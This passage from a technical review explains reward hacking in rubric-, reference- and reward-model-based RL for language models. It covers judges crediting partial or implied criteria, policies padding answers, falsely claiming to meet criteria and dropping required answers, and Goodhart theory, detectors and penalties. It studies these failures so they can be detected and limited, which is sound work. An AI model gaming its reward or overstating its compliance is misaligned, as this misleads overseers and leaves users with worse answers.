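If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points, and 13 of those points are for criteria that every panel model rejects, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative in one respect, because a criterion doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it.

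| Domain and judge | First measurement | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28% throughout | no upward trend |

More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem and behaved much like the smaller one. In medicine under the weak judge, both started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

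The rate can rise even if the policy is not getting better at fooling the judge. Once real improvement slows, fewer of the newly credited criteria are deserved, so the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. The growing gap between the training reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence of exploitation.

The 53,447 undeserved credits fall into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For the bicarbonate question, an answer might give the dose but not the four hours. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. For example, it might accept general advice to be careful as an explanation of the danger of correcting too fast. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

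The last kind of mistake would bring back the problem with candidate C. If the judge credits C with reporting an effusion because it mentions one, and the rubric has no negative criterion, C scores 1.00, the same as the perfect report.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A language model wrote the explanations and another sorted them into groups, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

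HealthBench checks the medical policies with different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores imply about 19%.

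The panel's members agreed with medical experts only about as well as the strong training judge did, which weakens the case for using the panel as the standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions on a separate set of answers, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2, and the weak one 76.3. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15% to 21% of credits it rejected in the strong-judge medical run may have been deserved.

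Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly. They took 1,000 outputs that a judge had credited on some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points compared with deleting generic statements.

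In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only states that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives it full credit.

Some policies learn to claim that they meet a rubric's criteria when they don't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model trained with SFT and then a rubric reward increasingly made such claims when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give these outputs high scores. After 600 steps, all eight outputs got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric gave GRPO no training signal in those groups.

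### A better judge and a longer answer

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a policy can exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. They compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the starting model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

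Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

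Using a stronger judge still helped. In a comparison by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, which used the strong judge in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

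The instructions for judging without a rubric may have favoured the starting model. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Such instructions would lower the scores of a trained policy that writes long lists. However, model judges often favour long answers, as GPT-4 did in the tests of PrefBERT, and these judges still preferred the short ones. Ratings by doctors would show how much the instructions mattered, but the study has none for these comparisons.

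### Does the imbalance in the rubrics cause the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics is the cause. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6%, and the rest didn't fit either type.

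The imbalance is hard to avoid, since a rubric writer can list what a good answer includes but can't foresee every way an answer could be wrong, bloated or misleading. An extra relevant sentence may earn points, and the rubric probably won't penalise it if it is false or unnecessary.

The policy changed as this explanation predicts. It met 27.6% of the presence criteria (by weight) before training and 42.5% after, while its score on the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

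HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The panel's overall rating of the policy's answers, given without a rubric, fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's questions or rubrics, so the smaller drop does not show what training on a more balanced rubric would do.

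This evidence is correlational because every run used rubrics with the same imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers across eight checkpoints and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, even if neither causes the other. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the presence score (−0.01), which suggests that answers contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall.

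The study also ran each configuration only once, so its confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs with different random seeds. All the policies came from the Qwen2.5 family.

In a later experiment, *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to HealthBench questions to pass or fail a whole rubric. Editing them to pass made them 23% to 46% longer on average, while editing them to fail cut them to between 42% and 62% of their original length. This supports the link between rubric scores and length, but it does not show that the longer answers were worse.

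*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how their scores were combined. When the reward was a weighted sum, the policy learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its answers covered more points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when scored on separate criteria supplied by physicians. In medicine and dialogue, changing the combination rule alone changed when this collapse happened. In science, the wording of the criteria also mattered.

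The imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found is probably only part of the explanation, because a policy could make the same trade under a rubric with more negative criteria.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this trade by setting the whole reward to 0 if the output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall similarly cancels the credit for the answer and for the positive criteria, instead of subtracting a few points.

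These rules can bring back the sparse rewards of exact match. If the effusion and the opacity are both essential, candidate A keeps its full score but B, C and D all get 0. GRPO then gives the omission no advantage over the false denial.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) keeps the sum but changes the weights. For each output, the judge sets the weight of every absence criterion so that violating it loses at least as many points as the output could gain from the content it guards. The X-ray rubric already follows this rule, because denying the effusion loses 6 points and reporting it earns only 5.

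Other methods change the criteria during training. Some rewrite them to match the policy's latest behaviour, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection at each step. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a warning signal computed from the policy's own probabilities.

Reweighting the criteria only helps with faults that at least one of them covers. The X-ray rubric would still not penalise the invented fracture under any weights. A general criterion such as "reports a finding that is not in the reference" would catch it, provided that the judge compares every sentence of the output with a reference report. Many open-ended questions have no reference that complete, so the judge would have to assess whether each extra claim is true without relying on one.

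## Why does raising a proxy reward eventually harm the real goal?

Rewards based on clinical metrics, step judges and rubrics all kept rising in some runs while the outputs stopped improving or got worse. Part of the reason is statistical and applies to any score that contains errors.

The simplest way to optimise a proxy reward is best-of-N selection, which samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that a report's true quality is the roll of a die. The proxy adds an error, which is the roll of a second die minus 3.5, so that the errors average zero. These are the averages for the winning report:

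| Reports sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 5.99 | 4.75 |
| 16 | 7.55 | 5.53 |
| 64 | 8.33 | 5.92 |

The score of a single report is right on average, but the highest score among 64 reports is about 2.4 points too high. Picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours candidates with overestimated scores as the number of candidates grows.

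But true quality also rises in every row. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for quality and error that are independent and normally distributed:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real, as with the dice. This kind of random error wastes part of the selection effort, but selecting harder never makes the result worse.

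### Errors that are not random

Raising a proxy reward eventually harms the real goal only if the proxy's errors are largest where its scores are highest. The Chamfer reward for X-ray reports has such an error, because it scores candidate C, which denies the effusion, above B, which omits it. Suppose a model cannot recognise the effusion and so never writes the perfect report, A. It writes D, which repeats a finding, 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. The Chamfer rewards for D, B and C are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.9875. Their scores on the invented rubric, used here as their true quality, are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.45.

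| Reports sampled | Chance that C wins | Average Chamfer reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.900 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.945 | 0.716 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.956 | 0.705 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.968 | 0.608 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.985 | 0.473 |

Choosing among four reports helps because it nearly always avoids D. Beyond four, there is little left to gain, and extra samples mainly raise the chance that C turns up. The reward rises in every row, but with 256 samples the quality is lower than with no selection. Reinforcement learning can lower quality sooner, because each update that reinforces C makes it more common.

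Gao and colleagues call the loss from random error "regressional" and the breakdown at unusual outputs "extremal", terms from an earlier classification of the ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target. In one of their examples of extremal error, longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model may learn to prefer length without limit, even when extra length no longer helps. They expect extremal error to cause most of the decline in their experiments.

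### How far can optimisation go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues measured the decline on a large scale. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this "gold" model and used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

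They expressed the amount of optimisation as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. The rise in the gold score, R, followed one of two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. Both constants are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of samples, N: KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

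Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 2.5, where R is 0.625 standard deviations of the gold score. This corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R peaks at βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL of about 20, and the gain falls to zero at a KL of about 148.

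Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 6 billion and 1.2 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

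Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. A later survey by Wang and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. It reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when they are used to train a policy.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model, in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from these methods. That curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

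Khalaf and colleagues explain why these curves have a single peak. They proved that for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, but it cannot peak again after a decline. They call reward hacking inevitable, although their theorem also allows steady improvement.

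### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, every possible output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given output suits a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons, each showing which of two outputs is better. If the policy's divergence from the starting policy is at most K, then

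gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two separate limits. The first comes from the divergence budget. The starting policy chooses without any information about the rewards, so the reward of its choice is normally distributed around the mean. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Setting f to t times the reward's excess over the mean gives

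gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so choosing one yields only the average reward. The gain therefore cannot exceed that of a policy that always picks the best of those 2pM outputs. For normally distributed rewards, this gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

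Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when K and the amount of data are large. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about eight trillion comparisons.

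The formula shows how too little data limits gains in true reward, but it doesn't explain why true reward would fall. In the construction behind the lower bound, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so the average proxy reward always equals the average true reward, and raising one raises the other. For true reward to fall, the proxy must be wrong about what the data show or about outputs they don't cover.

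To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies of each kind on increasing amounts of data, starting at 600 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they then used each proxy to choose among N outputs, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

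For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore clearly shows diminishing returns, but it barely distinguishes √log M from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, though √log M fitted the larger proxies better without noise.

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the results do not show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. They also worked only with an existing model's outputs, which they selected or reweighted, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

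### What carries over to a set-based reward

The limit from the divergence budget applies to any proxy, because its proof does not depend on how the proxy works. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, the same argument shows that its average can rise or fall by at most √(K/2). For example, the average true quality of a policy with a KL of 0.02 can have changed by at most 0.1.

The limit from the data does not apply to Chamfer distance and soft F1, because they do not learn from comparisons and so have no M. For each training prompt, they have a reference that shows what a good output contains, which is better than comparisons. Their errors come from the encoder and the formula, and collecting more references would not help the encoder distinguish a statement that an effusion is present from one that denies it. Gao's curves may describe the shape of the decline under such a score, but their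 constants were fitted to learned reward models and cannot be used to set a safe KL for Chamfer distance.

Another advantage of a reference-based score is that no report can score higher than an exact copy of the reference, so a correct report gets the best possible score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains why this is not enough. The best-known harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one. A second is to score a bad output below the best one but above the policy's current average. Training then moves towards the bad output and can stall there. Candidate C's Chamfer reward of 0.9875 is an error of this second kind, since it is below A's 1.00 but well above the example's average of 0.90.

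### Can a proxy be safe at any level of optimisation?

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. They proved that if every possible policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds when the comparison is limited to policies with close to the best proxy score.

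Even a proxy that ranks every single output correctly can fail this test. Chamfer distance and the rubric both put A first, B second and D third. Now compare a policy that writes A 60% of the time and D 40% of the time with one that always writes B:

| Policy | Average Chamfer reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| A 60% of the time, D 40% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Always B | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy must also match the relative sizes of the differences in true reward between outputs. In practice, this means the proxy must be the true reward on a different scale.

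When the number of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If all three rooms matter equally, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

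A second example from the same paper also applies to lists of findings. Counting each room equally is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the first two rooms together still count for more than the third but are now worth less. A reward that counts every finding equally has the same flaw under the X-ray rubric. It scores a report with only the two normal findings, worth 4 points together, higher than one with only the effusion, worth 5.

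The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* rejects it as too restrictive. Under this definition, a policy that scores low on the proxy but achieves excellent results also makes the proxy hackable, although training on the proxy would rarely find such a policy.

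### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near outputs on which the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can fail if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

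With a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero. It behaves like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally writes something with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. That adds at least 10 to the average reward with a KL of only 0.02. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in a thousand would require a KL of about 10.

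The new policy is no better than the old one, since 999 outputs in 1,000 are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that optimisation yields a huge proxy reward but no real gain. They do not show that the policy must end up worse than it started.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that appeared mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous and they could search only a tiny share of possible texts.

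*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested the effect of heavier tails by stretching a proxy's highest scores without changing how it ranked outputs. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward then rose and later collapsed, while the proxy reward tended to keep rising.

### Does a score between 0 and 1 escape?

Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. Chamfer rewards, soft F1 and rubric scores cannot exceed 1, so a rare output cannot raise the average by much, and a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. A sum of step scores does not guarantee this protection.

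GRPO also limits the advantage of each output. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, no advantage in a group of G outputs can exceed √(G − 1), however extreme the reward.

Bounding the reward does not prevent the other kinds of error. In the table of X-ray reports, quality collapsed even though every score was between 0 and 1. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so squeezing the scores into a narrower range without reordering them would not change which output it selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a bounded reward always limits how far the proxy can overstate quality, but that this limit is useful only if it is informative. If the proxy can overstate quality by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a worthless output can still get full marks.

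Even with light-tailed errors, raising the score can eventually erase any gain in quality if the size of the errors depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but is exact for very good and very bad outputs and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so pushing the score ever higher returns average quality to its starting level.

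Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards removes its incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, a score that averages over a report's sentences limits the penalty for missing a collapsed lung, however serious the consequences for the patient.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, provide a clear case of a bounded proxy that failed. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward ignored the answer:

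reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and limited to the range −3 to 3, so the reward cannot exceed 6. The researchers also tracked a true reward, not used in training, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

Over about 15,000 outputs, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. That flat line hid a collapse, as the results on 320 new questions show:

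| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average true reward | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true reward barely changed because right and wrong answers had nearly cancelled out before training, and missing answers counted as zero afterwards. The higher accuracy on answered questions is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, that accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one correct answer out of five).

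Sahoo and Shenk call the new behaviour strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is the best response to this reward. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and legal-sounding text whether or not it answers. Under that assumption, an essay scores the same with or without an answer. Abstaining beats only short answers, such as a bare "Answer: Yes", which scores about −1.1. The reward therefore encourages the model to write at length but doesn't, by itself, encourage it to leave out the answer.

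The length limit was that reason. Outputs could have at most 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which would not fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The answer had to come last, so a model that filled the space with citations and legal terms had no room left for it.

Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or was cut off. The second explanation seems likelier for most outputs, because so many stopped at the limit. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question. Both explanations involve the same flaw in the proxy, which did not reward the one line the user needed.

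The decline also began early. On 84 test questions, accuracy was 50.0% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44.0% after 30 and 33.3% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. These three checkpoints show no initial improvement, so the run looks more like Khalaf and colleagues' case of immediate decline than like Gao's curves. With only one training run and so few questions, the exact path of accuracy is uncertain.

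## How can over-optimisation be detected and limited?

The training reward cannot reveal over-optimisation, because it rises whether the outputs improve or only exploit its errors. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 health prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising and reached 72%.

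An independent measure therefore needs both new prompts and errors that differ from those of the training reward, which usually means using a judge from another model family. To find faults in a rubric, the judge must also work without it, as the judges did in one of the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. A measure loses some independence if developers use it to choose a checkpoint, because the chosen checkpoint's score is then partly due to luck.

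*Rubric Dropout* tests for over-optimisation by checking whether its two judges' scores move in opposite directions. It doesn't rely on the size of the gap between them, because one judge may simply be stricter, and a constant difference in strictness can't make the scores move in opposite directions. A judge whose errors change with the policy's style could still produce this pattern, so the paper also includes a reading of the outputs. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all the late answers to science prompts reached the length limit. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which is too expensive for marking every training output.

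### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

1. Show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in its prompt, ℓ_cond.
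3. Compute the same quantity for the same answer without the rubric, ℓ_prompt.
4. Average the differences:

Δ = average of [ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond]

If an answer's mean log-probability per token is −0.7 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the answer contributes −0.2 to the average. This average is normally negative because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its context. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

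Within each of the four main training runs, Δ correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Both rise early in training, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. A developer could save checkpoints, end training once Δ stops rising, and return to the checkpoint where it was highest.

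This signal shows when a policy has stopped getting better at following its rubric, but it would not have caught the faults in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, Δ kept rising until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### Testing detectors on known flaws

To test a detector, researchers need to know when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds a known flaw to the reward:

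training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the output had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with one feature per run. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs.

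They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed quantities both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. On each dataset, it began sooner for features that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Developers could look for such features in early outputs, before the policy exploits them.

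Self-praise did the most damage, lowering the score on an instruction-following test from 33.3 with clean training to 23.7, and the HealthBench score from 47.4 to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained model. The evaluator may have favoured the same features as the flawed judge, which would make Arena-Hard a poor check on this run.

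The detectors had access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not to the bonus. Wang and colleagues built RHDA, an agent that compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut, measures how common it is, and searches for the step where it became established. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that read the model's written reasoning one step at a time.

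| Detector | Total error in steps, over the runs it flagged | Hacked runs missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, two underlying models | 120 and 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, four underlying models | 198 to 420 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor that also sees the score | 300 | 3 |

The better version of RHDA was off by 20 steps on average, and 82 steps of its total error of 120 came from a single run in which hacking grew slowly. The comparison covers only the six hacked runs, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors raise false alarms. Real judges also have several biases at once, which are harder to separate than one added bonus.

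### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The KL penalty is the usual limit on optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* tested its effect with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training without the penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with it raised the true reward only slightly, to 16.81. A limit on KL restricts useful changes as much as harmful ones. Kwa and colleagues expect even a fixed cap on the KL to fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

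Early stopping avoids the late decline without changing the reward. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, so returning to the peak checkpoint would have gained three points. But early stopping requires an independent measure of quality at every checkpoint, and it can't help when quality falls from the beginning, as it seems to have in Sahoo and Shenk's legal model.

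*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1] over outputs y sampled from π

An output that is 10,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model counts as 9,999 in this average, compared with 9.2 in the KL divergence. The χ² penalty therefore much more strongly discourages outputs that the reference model would hardly ever write than the KL penalty does.

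The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting model's outputs, and let the σ's be the standard deviations of the two rewards there:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

We can split the proxy reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can account for a gain of at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

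The starting model in the best-of-N example writes candidate D 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. On its outputs, the Chamfer reward and the true quality have a correlation of 0.97. Yet the policy with the highest Chamfer reward always writes C, the false denial, and its quality is 0.45, below the starting model's 0.57. With the recommended χ² penalty, the best policy writes B 95% of the time and C 5%, and its quality is 0.73. The best possible KL penalty does almost as well, at 0.72.

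Estimating r is hard. If an expert rates 50 of the starting model's reports, there is a 61% chance that none of them is C. The sample then contains only B and D, and its correlation is exactly 1, so λ is 0 and the penalty disappears.

In the paper's language-model experiment, χ² regularisation reached a true reward of 16.94, 0.13 higher than the KL penalty. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across five runs (0.27). For each penalty, the paper reports results for whichever of several strengths gave the highest true reward, a measure that a developer normally wouldn't have.

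### Combining several scores

Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes it harder for a policy to offset a low score on one measure with high scores on others. Suppose one report scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three measures, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The uneven report has the higher sum (1.9 against 1.8) but a much lower product (0.08 against 0.22). When every measure is pass or fail, however, the product equals the minimum, and the reward is as sparse as exact match.

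In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) assume that each score is a good guide only up to some level, and use constraints to train the policy to reach that level without going far past it. The scores' weights change during training. In the usual form of this method, a score's weight grows while the score is below its target and shrinks once the score is above it.

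Someone still has to find the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding them by training several policies without a KL penalty, plotting each one's proxy reward against the score from a stronger reward model, and taking the most conservative turning point. This requires over-optimising several policies first. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a way to search for the targets within a single run. *Correlated Proxies* argues that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

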